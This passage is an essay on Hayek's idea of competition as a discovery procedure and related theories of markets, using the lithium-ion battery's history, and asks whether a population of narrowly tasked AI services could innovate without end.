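# Markets as discovery procedures, and whether a market of AI services could innovate without end

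## The argument from markets, and the terms it uses

In a market economy, people and firms decide for themselves what to make, buy and sell, and no one plans the whole. Such economies have long produced new goods and methods, and economists have several accounts of how this happens. One comes from Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), who called competition a "discovery procedure", a process that uncovers facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. These accounts suggest an argument about artificial intelligence. If people with limited knowledge and aims can together keep inventing, perhaps many AI systems with small jobs could do so too, without any of them aiming at endless invention.

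The lithium-ion battery is a useful example. It powers phones, laptops and electric cars, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The rise of lithium-ion batteries* (2026), values its market at more than USD 150 billion. Research began in publicly funded universities and laboratories after the oil crisis of 1973–74, and a central aim was to burn less imported oil by running road vehicles on electricity. The oil company Exxon sold an early lithium battery in 1977. Its negative electrode, the anode, was pure lithium metal, which grew needles with repeated charging. These could reach the other electrode, short the cell and start a fire. *History of the lithium-ion battery*, a review from within battery research, lists three more lithium-metal batteries that reached the market and failed, two because of safety problems and one because it took hours to charge.

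In 1980 a team under John Goodenough at Oxford reported a better positive electrode, or cathode, made of lithium cobalt oxide, but had no suitable anode to go with it. Akira Yoshino, a chemist at the Japanese company Asahi Kasei, recounts in his Nobel lecture, *Brief History and Future of the Lithium-Ion Battery* (2019), that he had a promising anode made from a plastic that conducts electricity, but every cathode he knew of was useless with it because none contained lithium. On the last working day of 1982, while clearing his office, he got round to reading the Oxford paper. Early the next year, the two electrodes worked together in a test tube. The plastic then proved too bulky and too sensitive to heat, and the search for a carbon replacement stalled until a fibre research centre elsewhere in the company developed a new carbon fibre that happened to suit. The company's explosives business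 lent its testing ground, where Yoshino's team dropped a steel weight on the cell to see whether it would burn, and it did not.

Sony brought the lithium-ion battery to market in 1991, and a joint venture of Asahi Kasei and Toshiba followed in 1992. The first customers made portable electronics such as camcorders, which sold for enough to absorb the cost of the battery. Then mobile phones went digital and their chips needed only 3 volts instead of 5.5, so one lithium-ion cell could replace three nickel ones, and phone makers switched. Growing sales led to larger-scale production, which lowered prices. According to the IEA, annual demand in 2025 was almost 1,000 times its level in 2000, and the average cell cost 97% less. The early researchers had wanted electric cars from the start, but these became a mass product only after 2010, once demand from portable electronics and phones had helped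 make batteries cheaper.

The battery is a good example of an innovation without an overall plan, but plenty of people planned parts of it. Governments paid for the early science, and the IEA notes elsewhere that the British government funded the first patent. China included electric vehicles in four consecutive Five-Year Plans, and from 2015 to 2019 it subsidised only cars whose batteries came from approved suppliers, all of them Chinese. Some of the decisive transfers weren't market transactions either. Yoshino read about the cathode in a scientific paper and got the carbon fibre from colleagues. The battery is therefore a rather poor example of an innovation that markets produced alone.

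### The argument

From histories like this one can build the following argument.

1. Market economies have gone on producing new goods and methods.
2. No participant aimed at that outcome. Each had limited knowledge and limited goals.
3. The process did the work, through dispersed knowledge, varied trials, selection by profit and loss, and imitation of what succeeded.
4. AI services, meaning AI systems that each do a limited task with limited resources, could take the participants' place.

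The argument's conclusion is that a population of AI services could innovate open-endedly, though none of the services has open-ended goals. "Open-endedly" here means that the population would keep producing things that are both new and intelligible to an observer, with no fixed end point.

The battery's history fits most of premise 3. The knowledge was scattered, with the cathode in Oxford and an anode in Japan. Researchers also tried different approaches. *History of the lithium-ion battery* concludes that if they had stayed fixed on lithium metal, which looked far better on paper, the whole revolution might never have happened. Selection came only partly from the market. Customers rejected the battery that took hours to charge, which is selection by profit and loss. But by Sony's own account, as relayed in The Asia Business Daily's *Asahi Kasei Struggles with Commercialization*, the company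 started six research projects, reviewed them every month and dropped them one by one, so managers made those choices before any customer could.

Premise 2 needs the most scrutiny. Yoshino wanted a safe rechargeable battery, which is a limited goal. It is less clear what Sony wanted, but a company that intends to keep making money for as long as it exists has a goal with no natural end. If such open-ended goals drive people to start the trials, then premise 3 credits the process with something its participants contribute. Premise 4 would also be in doubt, because AI services without that motive could only partly replace the participants.

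The conclusion is also limited to the claim that such a population *could* innovate. It doesn't cover how fast the population would innovate or whether anyone would like what it made.

The argument from markets would still matter if it held, because it would mean that innovation could continue without a self-directed agent. Superhuman AI is often pictured as a single agent that sets its own goals and improves itself. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, observes that studies of superintelligence have typically assumed something like a mind inside a rational agent. He instead treats agents as one class of product that AI development can yield, and denies that they are necessary for progress. If only a self-directed agent can keep innovating, anyone who wants the innovations must also accept the agent and the problem of controlling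 something whose goals its makers did not choose.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argues that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, which is a weaker claim than that it must set its own goals. The paper sketches four overlapping routes to open-endedness. One is reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, and the paper mentions agents that choose their own goals as a refinement of it. Another is evolutionary, with programs that vary a stock of candidates and keep the better ones. The paper also points to groups of agents that adapt to each other, which is already fairly close to a market. So the argument from markets contradicts the view that one self-directed AI is required, but not the position of Hughes and colleagues.

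Even if the argument were sound, it would not settle whether such a population is safe. Hughes and colleagues warn that open-ended systems are hard to steer because they often have no well-defined objective that a designer could change. They also warn that a system made of safe components can still be unsafe.

### The terms

A *market* is an arrangement in which buyers and sellers trade at prices that each is free to refuse. For example, phone makers in the early 1990s took part in a market when they chose between nickel and lithium cells.

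A *firm* is an organisation that buys what it needs, directs its own people in using it, and sells the result. Asahi Kasei is a firm, and so is a bakery with two employees.

*Profit* is what remains of a firm's revenue after it has paid its costs, and *loss* is the shortfall when revenue doesn't cover them. A firm that spends 90 on making cells has a profit of 10 if it sells them for 100, and a loss of 10 if it sells them for 80. *Three Views of Entrepreneurial Opportunity* (Sarasvathy, Dew and colleagues, 2003) recounts a narrower meaning that the economist Frank Knight gave profit in 1921. For Knight, profit is what is left after a firm has met all its contracts, and it rewards the entrepreneur for bearing uncertainty that nobody can put odds on.

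A *bounded actor* is a participant with limited knowledge, computing capacity and resources. An example is a shop owner who needs a supplier, rings three, and takes the first with an acceptable price. The idea comes from the American social scientist Herbert Simon, who introduced the phrase "bounded rationality" in 1957. He was criticising the "economic man" of standard theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes this figure as having complete information about his options, foreseeing the consequences of each, and being able to solve whatever optimisation problem picks out the best. The entry gives an example from the statistician Leonard Savage of how odd this standard is. To comply fully with the theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computing cost more than the prize.

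Simon's actors *satisfice*, meaning they look for an option that is good enough and can be found with a reasonable amount of time and thought. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes two ways of doing so. A manager can simplify the problem enough to find the exact best answer to the simplified version, or keep more of the real problem and settle for a decent answer. Simon had machines in mind as well as people, and wrote of the limited computational powers "of men and computers".

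A point in the same lecture bears on premise 3. Economists had long counted the fact that people buy less of a good when its price rises as a success for the theory of economic man. Simon cites Gary Becker, an economist friendly to the standard theory, who observed that the same pattern would appear under many other decision rules, including quite foolish ones. Suppose that shoppers with 100 to spend divide it between bread and cheese at random, so that on average 50 goes on each. At a price of 1 they buy 50 loaves on average, and at a price of 2 they buy 25. Demand falls because the shoppers can afford less bread, even though none of them weighed anything up. Simon goes further and says he knows of nothing in aggregate economic data that only a theory of maximising could explain, though he grants that proving this would take a much longer review. The setting can therefore produce a result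 that theorists had credited to the people in it, though buying less bread is a much simpler result than inventing a battery.

An actor is *goal-directed* if it chooses actions because it expects them to bring about some result. Yoshino was goal-directed when he went looking for a cathode. A goal may be narrow, like his, or open-ended, like making profits grow indefinitely. How bounded an actor is does not determine how open-ended its goals are. A street trader with no savings who is bad at arithmetic may want ever more money, and a very capable computer program can have no goal beyond finishing its current task. Premise 2 requires both that actors be bounded and that their goals be limited, but showing that people are bounded in Simon's sense establishes only that their knowledge and computing are limited.

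*AI service* is Drexler's term. An entry on the online forum LessWrong defines it as an AI system that has a task to do and limits on what it delivers, the resources it uses and the time it takes. One example is a system that translates a contract and then stops. According to Drexler, the tasks that services can perform include developing new services.

### Three things called discovery

Economists use "discovery" for at least three things, and the argument from markets goes wrong if one runs them together.

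A market can discover a price. Suppose three people each own a bicycle and would sell it for at least 10, 20 and 30, while three others would pay up to 35, 25 and 15. At any price between 20 and 25, two bicycles are sold and no willing buyer or seller is left over. None of the six knows this range at the start, and they find it through their bids and offers. But the amounts they were willing to accept and pay had already fixed the range before the bidding began.

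Another kind of discovery is finding an unused opportunity. For example, the same bicycle may sell for 20 in one town and 40 in the next without anyone noticing. Someone who notices can buy in the first town and sell in the second until the gap closes. Here too, the facts already existed, but no one had put them together.

There is also inventing something new. Before Yoshino's team dropped the steel weight, no one anywhere knew whether that cell would burn, and someone had to build it and test it to find out.

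One way to tell these apart is to imagine a clerk with a single file of everything the participants know. The clerk could calculate the price and would spot the gap between the two towns, but wouldn't find the invention, because it isn't in the file. Sarasvathy and colleagues draw a similar line. When they treat the market as a discovery process, they assume that the economy as a whole holds complete information and that individuals hold uneven pieces of it. When they treat it as a creative process, they assume that even the whole has only part of the information. They match this to Knight's kinds of uncertainty, since people in a discovery process can learn the odds by repeated trials, while in a creative process there are no odds to learn.

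Their labels can be misleading, however, because they depend on whether supply and demand already exist. Trading on a price gap counts as "recognition" because both exist. Finding a cure for a disease counts as "discovery", even though it takes invention, because the demand exists and only the supply is missing.

The border between an unused opportunity and an invention is also less sharp than the example of the clerk suggests. Alvarez and Barney (2007), in *Discovery and Creation*, ask whether entrepreneurs find existing opportunities or create them by acting, and concede that any particular case can be described either way. Yoshino's afternoon with the Oxford paper can be too. Both halves of the battery were already known, which makes it an overlooked opportunity, but nobody could be sure they would work together until he tried them in a test tube. Buchanan and Vanberg (1991), in *The Market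 as a Creative Process*, still think the difference matters. In a passage that Sarasvathy and colleagues quote, they object that talk of discovery introduces a *telos*, an end point the market is supposedly moving towards, which actually comes from the observer.

Premise 1 of the argument about AI services concerns invention, so evidence about prices does little to support it. An experiment in which very simple traders arrive at the right price supports premise 3 as far as prices go, but it is little evidence of where new products will come from. A market could close every price gap within seconds even if nobody in it ever brought anything new to sell.

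## Competition as a way of finding things out

Hayek's theory of competition began with an objection he made in his 1937 essay "Economics and Knowledge", reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order* (1948). Other economists, he argued, explained how a market settles down by assuming that everyone in it already knows everything relevant. This explains nothing, because a market where everyone has that knowledge has settled by definition. Hayek wanted to know how people who each hold a fragment of the knowledge come to act as if someone had planned the whole.

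He started from the idea of plans that fit together. A market is in equilibrium, in his sense, when each person's plan relies on exactly the actions that other people intend to take. In his example, brickmakers are making bricks for 100 houses, plumbers are preparing pipes for 100, and families are saving to buy 100. They can all carry out their plans unless something from outside, such as a fire, interferes. But if the brickmakers are preparing for 120 houses, someone is bound to be disappointed. Bricks for 20 houses will pile up in the yard, and the brickmakers will have to cut their prices or make fewer.

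The claim that markets tend towards equilibrium means that people's expectations become more accurate as they trade. Hayek insisted that this was a factual claim that could turn out false. He also admitted that economists were "pretty much in the dark" about when it holds and how people learn.

Hayek got further with the question of how much each person has to know. A brickmaker will find out about unsold bricks because his plan depends on selling them. He may never find out that his clay would make porcelain worth ten times as much, because nothing in his plan makes him discover this. Hayek concluded that a market may be in equilibrium only because some people have no chance of learning facts that would change their plans. This is a problem for the argument from markets, because an AI service that only carries out its task would learn about whatever gets in the way of the task but might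 never learn that there was something better to do.

### A shortage of tin

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, used the market for tin to show what prices do. In his example, tin has become scarcer, either because a source has failed or because someone has found a new use for it, and he stressed that it doesn't matter which. He gave no figures, so the ones here are invented.

Tin costs $20,000 a tonne, and the mines supply 100 tonnes a month. Canners buy 50 tonnes, solder makers 30, and makers of tin figures 20. Then a mine that produced 15 tonnes a month floods. At $20,000 the buyers still want 100 tonnes, but only 85 are for sale. Buyers who can't get enough tin offer more, and the price rises.

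Above $22,000, the figure makers switch half their range to a zinc alloy and buy 10 tonnes less. Above $23,000, the canners put a thinner coat of tin on some of their cans, which saves 3 tonnes. Above $24,000, the owner of an old, high-cost mine reopens it and produces 2 tonnes. The solder makers have no substitute and would pay up to $40,000, so they go on buying 30 tonnes. Users now want the same 87 tonnes that the mines supply, so the price stops rising a little above $24,000.

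Hardly anyone involved needs to know about the flood. The figure makers know what tin costs, what the zinc alloy costs, and which figures their customers will accept in zinc. Their orders raise the price of zinc a little, so a company that galvanises fences looks for ways to use less of it, without knowing why the price rose. Hayek traced the effect in this way from tin to its substitutes, and then to the substitutes for those.

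Suppose a ministry knows about the flood but not about the users, and cuts everyone's tin by 15%. The figure makers lose 3 tonnes worth $22,000 a tonne to them, and the solder makers lose 4.5 tonnes worth $40,000 a tonne. The canners lose 7.5 tonnes, of which the first 3 were worth $23,000 a tonne and the rest, we assume, $40,000 a tonne. The total loss is $495,000 a month. When users responded to the price instead, they gave up tin worth $289,000 and the old mine spent $48,000 to produce its 2 tonnes, for a total of $337,000.

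The ministry could have matched the market if it had known four figures: 22, 23, 24 and 40 thousand dollars. Hayek accepted this, writing that a single mind holding all the information could conceivably have reached the same solution. So the tin example is about finding a price. No one in it invents anything, since the zinc alloy, the thinner coat and the old mine all existed before the flood.

### Why the ministry cannot just ask

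Hayek thought the ministry would fail if it tried to collect the four figures by sending out a form, because they involve what he called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples were a shipper who makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent who knows little except which opportunities are open this week.

Much of this knowledge is local, and its detail is lost when it is added up. To produce a statistic, an official has to group together items that differ in location and quality. But a manager whose factory will run out of tin on Friday needs to know whether the nearest tonne is across town or on another continent.

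This knowledge also goes out of date. A report about unused space on a steamer, for example, is worthless once the steamer has sailed. Hayek argued that economic problems arise only because things change, and that managers spend much of their time on small adjustments, such as finding another supplier when the usual one fails to deliver.

Some of the knowledge that markets use can't be written on a form. In his 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (English translation 2002), Hayek described much of this knowledge as an ability to detect certain conditions, which people could not recite to a government agency. They can use this ability only once prices have shown them what is in demand. For example, a maker of metal figures may have no opinion about zinc alloys until tin becomes expensive. Then she picks up a sample and sees that it will take paint. If the agency had asked her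 a month earlier at what price she would switch, she could not have given a useful answer. AI may let a central office collect and calculate more, but that would not help when people have not yet formed the answers it needs.

Hayek accepted planning, which everyone in the tin market does, and saw the dispute as one about who should do it. In 1945 he also allowed that a body of well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, although someone would still have to choose the experts. His case against the central office is therefore stronger for daily adjustments than for research. The lithium-ion battery fits this quite well, since Yoshino found his cathode in a published paper.

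### Competing when nobody knows the answer

In his 1946 lecture "The Meaning of Competition", Hayek argued that sellers do not compete in the state that economics textbooks call perfect competition. In that state, many small sellers offer an identical product, anyone may enter the market, and everyone has complete knowledge of the relevant facts. Hayek reasoned that a seller in such a market has no way to try to win customers. Advertising is pointless because buyers already know everything, there is no room to undercut anyone, and a seller who improved the product would no longer be selling the identical one.

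The textbook also assumes that producers know the lowest cost at which they could make the product. According to Hayek, they find this out only by competing. At any moment one producer can usually make the product most cheaply, but someone else overtakes him while he is still trying to win more of the market. Buyers also learn through competition which doctor or grocer will serve them well.

Hayek thought such a market could be worth having even if sellers didn't pass on every saving. Suppose a product costs 100 to make, and someone with special skill makes it for 50 and sells it for 75. The seller's profit is large, but buyers pay 25 less than before, and resources worth 50 are free for other uses. His test was whether people are better off than they would be without competition, for instance if only licensed producers could make the product.

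This lecture comes closest to treating competition as a source of new things. Hayek called the solution of society's economic problem "a voyage of exploration into the unknown", in which people try to find better ways of doing things. But he said little about where those better ways come from.

### The lecture of 1968

Hayek began the lecture that gave the discovery procedure its name by observing that it would be absurd to hold a race or an examination, or to offer a prize for poems, if we knew in advance who would win. Economic competition is likewise wasteful if somebody already has the facts. It is therefore useful only where its outcome is unpredictable, and that outcome will generally differ from anything anyone could have deliberately aimed at.

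If outcomes are unpredictable, many people will guess wrong, and Hayek held that competition does good by disappointing some of them. The brickmakers who prepared for 120 houses change their plans because they can't sell the bricks. People's expectations come to agree because they keep having to revise the ones that prove wrong. Hayek compared this to negative feedback, which is how a thermostat works when it turns on the heating in a room that is too cold.

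So pay and profit can't track merit. The solder makers in the tin example pay 20% more for their tin because of a flood they had nothing to do with. Hayek thought that prices serve mainly to show people what to do, rather than to make them work harder, and that incomes must therefore change for reasons unrelated to anyone's virtues or faults.

He then distinguished a market order from an economy. An *economy*, in his strict sense, is an organisation, such as a household or a firm, in which someone uses means to serve a single ranking of ends. A market order, which he called a *catallaxy*, has no such ranking, because each participant has his own ends, and these often conflict. Hayek thought a market order had the advantages of serving many different purposes at once and using the knowledge of all its participants, whereas an organisation's decisions can use only what its managers know. But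 he acknowledged that a market order doesn't ensure that the needs most people regard as more important are met before less important ones. For example, tin may go into solder for a yacht's stereo while a charity goes short of cans.

A company that runs a thousand AI services for its own purposes would be running an economy in Hayek's sense, even if the services bill each other. His argument that a market order uses everyone's knowledge would not automatically apply to it.

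Without a common ranking, it is hard to say what a market order does well. Adding up the value of what it produces would require a scale that everyone shares. The comparison of $495,000 with $337,000 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because it measures the value of tin by what users can pay. Hayek answered that a market order improves the prospects of any person picked at random, though nobody can predict who will gain, and each person's share depends partly on luck.

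Hayek also argued that markets should be compared with other methods we could actually use. He granted that people could produce more if all the knowledge that anyone has or could acquire were available in one place and could be put into a computer. But nobody knows how to achieve that, so he thought it unfair to judge markets by it. This principle seems right to me, but it doesn't show that markets do better than the alternatives. Hayek's evidence for that was mostly an impression. He thought it hard, in a competitive economy, to find unused ways of giving consumers better or cheaper goods, and that when one does exist, the government or some private power has usually been blocking it. There are also options besides a free market and a planned economy. For example, much of the early work on batteries took place in public laboratories.

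Late in the lecture, Hayek wrote that he did not wish to examine competition's role in technological progress there. He had deliberately begun with societies in which most techniques are generally known, so "discovery" in the lecture mainly means finding prices and spotting opportunities that others have overlooked. He came closest to discussing invention in a passage on poorer countries, where a few people who try new procedures can make it necessary for the rest to imitate them. This supports the part of premise 3 about imitation, although the procedures may be new only to that country.

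Other economists have since extended the idea. In 2014, Pedro Bento published a model of innovation under Hayek's title. According to *Power & Market*, a blog of the Mises Institute, his approach is new to standard economics, though perhaps familiar to readers of the evolutionary economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter.

### Noticing what others miss

Hayek wrote that entrepreneurs constantly look for unexploited opportunities, but he did not explain how anyone comes to see one. The economist Israel Kirzner made this question the centre of his book *Competition and Entrepreneurship* (1973). His answer was *alertness*, the ability to notice an opportunity that was open to everyone but that nobody had seen.

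Alertness differs from searching. Someone who looks for a cheaper supplier knows what she doesn't know, and can decide how many hours the search is worth. Nobody can make that calculation about an opportunity they don't know exists. When someone does notice such an opportunity, it surprises her, and she may wonder how she missed it.

In the earlier example, a bicycle sells for 20 in one town and 40 in the next. At these prices, a seller in the first town who wants 25 keeps his bicycle, and a buyer in the second who would pay 35 goes without. Both would gain from a deal, but neither knows that the other exists. A trader notices the gap and starts buying in the first town and selling in the second. Her trades push the first price up to 25 and the second down to 35, and other people see her profit and copy her. The seller and the buyer have now in effect traded with each other, and their plans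 fit together.

In Kirzner's account, alertness to price gaps moves a market towards coordination. A price gap shows that some people have mistakenly sold too cheaply or paid too much, and those who notice it can profit by correcting the mistake. Joseph Schumpeter's entrepreneur, by contrast, upsets a settled market by introducing something new.

Kirzner's account helps fill the gap that Hayek left in 1937, because an alert person can learn things she would never have learned by following her existing plan. But it is less clear how reliable alertness is. Kirzner held that people tend to notice what it would benefit them to notice. That is plausible, but we can't infer from it how many opportunities go unnoticed, and no one can count opportunities that no one has noticed.

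The account also requires traders to be open to gains unrelated to what they are already doing. A translation service that finishes a contract and stops will not act on the fact that translators into another language earn twice as much. Its owner might notice, but then the alertness comes from the owner.

Kirzner later extended the idea of alertness to production, where an entrepreneur sees that materials costing 60 today could become a product that will sell for 100 next year. But if the product is new, next year's price doesn't exist yet, so no one can notice it. Buchanan and Vanberg's objection to talk of discovery is therefore much stronger here than in the bicycle example.

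### Whether anyone can test the theory

Hayek claimed that nobody can verify the theory of competition in the cases where it is of interest. To measure how well competition brings facts to light, one would need a list of all the facts it could have uncovered, and anyone with such a list would not need competition. He allowed that an observer could set up an artificial situation and know all the facts beforehand, but thought that the result would be of little interest and the experiment probably not worth carrying out. One can still check whether societies that rely on competition find out more than others do, and he thought the history of civilisation shows emphatically that they do. He added that science is in the same position, because nobody can prove scientifically that its methods are the best.

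The appeal to history is weak evidence. Societies that rely on competition also differ from others in their laws, schools, wealth and much else, so comparing them doesn't show how much competition contributed.

The artificial situation has turned out to be more interesting than Hayek expected. In a typical market experiment, the experimenter privately tells each buyer what a unit is worth to him and each seller what a unit costs her. The experimenter can then calculate the price at which supply meets demand, but the traders can't. In *Discovery processes, science, and 'knowledge–how'* (2015), Vernon Smith, an American economist who ran such experiments from the 1960s onwards, presents Hayek's ideas about competition as important both for justifying the experiments and for understanding their results.

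Smith gave the name "Hayek hypothesis" to the claim that people can realise the gains from trade even when information is scattered among them, nobody directs the market, and traders don't simply take prices as given. *Markets as economizers of information* (Al-Ubaydli and Boettke, 2012) reports that he found strong support for it in laboratory markets. The paper then tests the hypothesis with data from field experiments, which also generally supported Hayek's predictions.

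I think Hayek too quickly dismissed tests in which the experimenter already knows the right price. She can check whether a way of trading leads people to that price, and if it does, she has some reason to trust the same way of trading where nobody knows the price. An engineer similarly checks a new thermometer in melting ice and boiling water, whose temperatures she already knows, before relying on it elsewhere.

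That trust doesn't extend to invention. Smith notes that he uses "discovery" to include knowledge that no one thought possible, but an experimenter who has assigned all the values and costs already has the information needed to work out the result.

Irwin and Yuengert (2016), in *The Laboratory as a Discovery Process*, trace Hayek's doubts to another source, his scepticism about efficiency as an economic concept. Experimenters usually score a market by its efficiency, meaning the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders obtain. Hayek's scepticism fits his view that one cannot value the outcome of a whole market order by adding up sums of money, as an experimenter can with the gains in a laboratory.

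His 1937 essay suggests how much of the theory can still be tested outside the laboratory. A researcher could ask brickmakers what they expect to sell next year, compare the answers with their sales, and see whether the errors shrink. This would test whether plans come to fit together. It wouldn't show how much the brickmakers had overlooked, which we would need to know to judge how good a market is at discovery in the fuller sense.

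### When the discovery is a new technology

In *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013), the evolutionary economist Ulrich Witt addresses an issue Hayek set aside. He argues that nobody can predict the consequences of innovations, so competition through innovation is not clearly good for everyone. In his view, this undermines the position of those free-market defenders who reject redistribution and environmental concerns outright.

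He sets out the details in a working paper of the same title (2011). Price competition produces knowledge of which plans will work in present conditions, which he calls situational knowledge. Competition through innovation produces technological knowledge, about new products, materials and methods. He accepts that the second kind of competition may matter more in the long run. But price competition tends to settle a market, while a successful innovation unsettles it and takes customers from existing products.

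Some people lose as a result. A worker may have spent ten years learning a skill that a new machine makes worthless. Average income may grow, but hers may not, or not soon enough to help her. She can't buy insurance either, because no insurer covers losses from inventions that nobody has made yet. Hayek regarded most calls for "social justice" as attempts by particular groups to keep the position they were used to. Witt suggests another explanation: voters don't know whether the next innovation will ruin them, so they support unemployment benefits and similar payments as a form of collective insurance. This is an inference about their motives, but it would explain why majorities support such payments and not only the groups that receive them.

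Innovations can also harm people who have no part in the market for them. Witt's main example is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and hairspray. CFCs had been in wide use for years before anyone discovered that they damage the ozone layer. The remedies economists often recommend, having whoever causes the harm bargain with the victims or pay a tax, can't be applied to a harm nobody has foreseen. Witt sees a dilemma here for liberals. Leaving innovators free to proceed may violate other people's rights in ways nobody can yet describe, but protecting those rights strictly would mean forbidding any innovation with far-reaching effects. He argues that because nobody has the knowledge to weigh these options in advance, the decision falls to voters and depends on their attitude to risk.

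Hayek's lectures suggest a reply. He said that competition works by disappointing people, and that some people's incomes must sometimes fall through no fault of their own. He also thought that we can hope to spare particular groups an absolute fall in living standards only if the economy is growing fast. If so, holding back innovation to protect those groups would also hold back the growth that could pay for their protection.

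A Hayekian would ask what the attainable alternative to the market was in the case of CFCs. An office that licensed new chemicals in the 1930s would have known no more about the ozone layer than the manufacturers did. It could have prevented the harm only by refusing nearly everything, and nobody would have found out which of the refused products were harmless and useful. Witt argues that the knowledge to decide in advance does not exist, which is as much an objection to the office as to the market.

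I think this reply succeeds against the idea that officials should decide beforehand which innovations to allow, but it does less well against Witt's conclusions. The fact that losses are unavoidable is no argument against compensating the losers, and Witt points out that Hayek endorsed a guaranteed minimum for people who can't earn a living in the market. The price of CFCs didn't reflect their harm, because nobody owned the ozone layer or charged for damaging it. Scientists discovered the harm, and governments then agreed to phase the gases out. Another attainable option is to let a product onto the market, pay people to watch for harm, and restrict the product once they find some. By Hayek's own test, this looks better than competition alone.

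None of this casts doubt on the claim that markets innovate, which Witt takes for granted. He writes that when price competition reduces profits, people who are used to making them look for ways to restore them, and some find a new product. In his account, the search starts with participants who want to keep making a profit, a less limited goal than premise 2 allows them.

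## How markets select among firms, and what they reward

In Witt's account, people look for new products because they want their profits back. By contrast, the American economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that a market sorts firms by their results, whatever the people running them intended. Firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses.

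Alchian was responding to a dispute about how managers think. Textbooks assumed that a firm maximises its profit, for example by hiring until one more worker would cost more than he brings in. But in 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported that businessmen set prices by a rule of thumb based on their full costs (Levallois 2008, *One Analogy Can Hide Another*). Economists then argued for years about whether this refuted the textbook assumption.

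Alchian argued that when the future is uncertain, nobody can follow the instruction to maximise profit. Suppose a bakery will make a profit of between 20 and 40 next year if it stays where it is, and anything from a loss of 30 to a profit of 120 if it moves to the railway station. The owner can prefer the safer range or the wider one, but neither range is the maximum. She will find out which choice would have earned more only after she has chosen.

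A firm can survive without making the largest possible profit. The bakery only has to cover its costs, and how hard that is depends on the other bakeries in town. Alchian compared this to a race, in which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. He added that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to lucky risk-takers instead of careful people who gather the facts.

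### Travellers and coin-tossers

Alchian showed how much selection can do without anyone's foresight by imagining thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might call them wise. If the petrol then moves to a different road, travellers stranded there can set off again. The pattern of traffic changes although no traveller has changed course. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict the pattern without knowing anything about the travellers.

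He applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise, and every manager says in a survey that he has not changed his workforce. Firms that already happened to use more machinery and fewer workers now have lower costs than their competitors, so more of them survive. The average firm ends up with fewer workers per machine, as textbook theory predicts, even though no manager replaced workers with machines. This resembles Becker's point that shoppers who spend at random still buy less bread when its price rises.

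Alchian stressed that selection picks from the actions people actually try, not from some set of perfect actions. If none of the travellers had happened to take the road with petrol, all of them would have run out. The travellers also only choose among existing roads, and none of them builds a new one.

His other example came from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing on average. If the players leave the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs are still playing after a thousand years. The number is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the time, so a game a hundred times as long leaves about a tenth as many pairs.

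Alchian argued that a company's age is no evidence of skill until we know how many companies started out with it and what risks they took. A family that stayed ahead in a coin-tossing game for a thousand years by luck would probably believe it had a gift for the game. Alchian even suggested that the real economy might have fewer old firms than luck alone would produce.

Alchian started by assuming that firms act at random, though he didn't think they really do, and then added people who imitate and experiment. People imitate because they can't work out the best action, and because failure is easier to excuse when they have copied a successful competitor than when they have tried their own idea. He thought that many business conventions, such as standard markups, were copied from past successes. Someone who copies badly may also happen to do something new that works, which others then copy.

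This gives some support to premise 2 of the argument from markets, because a person who only meant to imitate could still innovate. But Alchian also wrote that people innovate deliberately, out of hope for great success or fear of failure, and he did not estimate how much innovation comes from each source.

Alchian had less faith in trial and error by a single firm. He compared such a firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of the rock it is on but might have to go down first to reach the top of the mound. Conditions also change, so a manager can't tell whether this year's results are better because of what she did. He thought the economy finds what works because many firms try many things at once, and the firms that guessed wrong bear most of the losses.

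### Penrose's objection

Edith Penrose, an economist who studied how firms grow, criticised Alchian in "Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm" (1952). Alchian had written that plants grow on the sunny side of a building because the leaves that get more sun grow faster, not because they want to. Penrose replied that firms do want things and try to change their surroundings as well as adapt to them. For example, a firm can advertise or persuade a government to tax imports.

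She also asked why firms should compete at all. Living things compete because they produce more offspring than can survive. Firms don't reproduce, and new ones appear because someone expects to make money. Without that desire, there may never be more firms than the market can support; three unambitious bakeries with no new competitors, for example, could all survive indefinitely.

Alchian answered in 1953 that his theory "stands independently of the biological analogy". He said that an early draft had contained no biology, and that readers had urged him to add it to make the theory easier to understand. Levallois suspects that this explanation was an easy way out, but he also finds that the core argument is statistical. Alchian had learned statistics from the methods of R. A. Fisher, a statistician and biologist. In a footnote, Alchian compared firms to atoms, which don't know the laws of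 physics. Levallois traces the logic to statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains how a gas behaves from the random motion of its molecules.

The reply answers the complaint about biology but not the question about newcomers. A statistical theory of survival also needs a supply of firms that differ. Alchian wrote that the economist needs only to know the conditions for survival and to have participants who offer varied ways of doing business. He said both requirements were met, which was reasonable for the United States in 1950. That would not automatically be true of AI services, since somebody would have to create and pay for them.

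### Routines

Selection can improve a population only if something persists. If a bakery changed all its methods every January, we couldn't use last year's profit to predict this year's. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed that a firm's *routines*, its regular ways of doing things, are what persists. A bakery's routines include its recipes, the order in which it fills the ovens, what it does with yesterday's bread, and how it decides whether to buy another oven.

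Much of a firm's routine is unwritten. Each person knows a part and responds to what the others do, so the firm keeps its knowledge by using it. Nelson and Winter also described routines as a truce. In a bakery, the bakers and the manager may disagree about how long a break should be, and the usual fifteen minutes spares them from arguing about it every day. Changing a routine can restart the argument, which helps explain why firms often keep a method that is no longer profitable.

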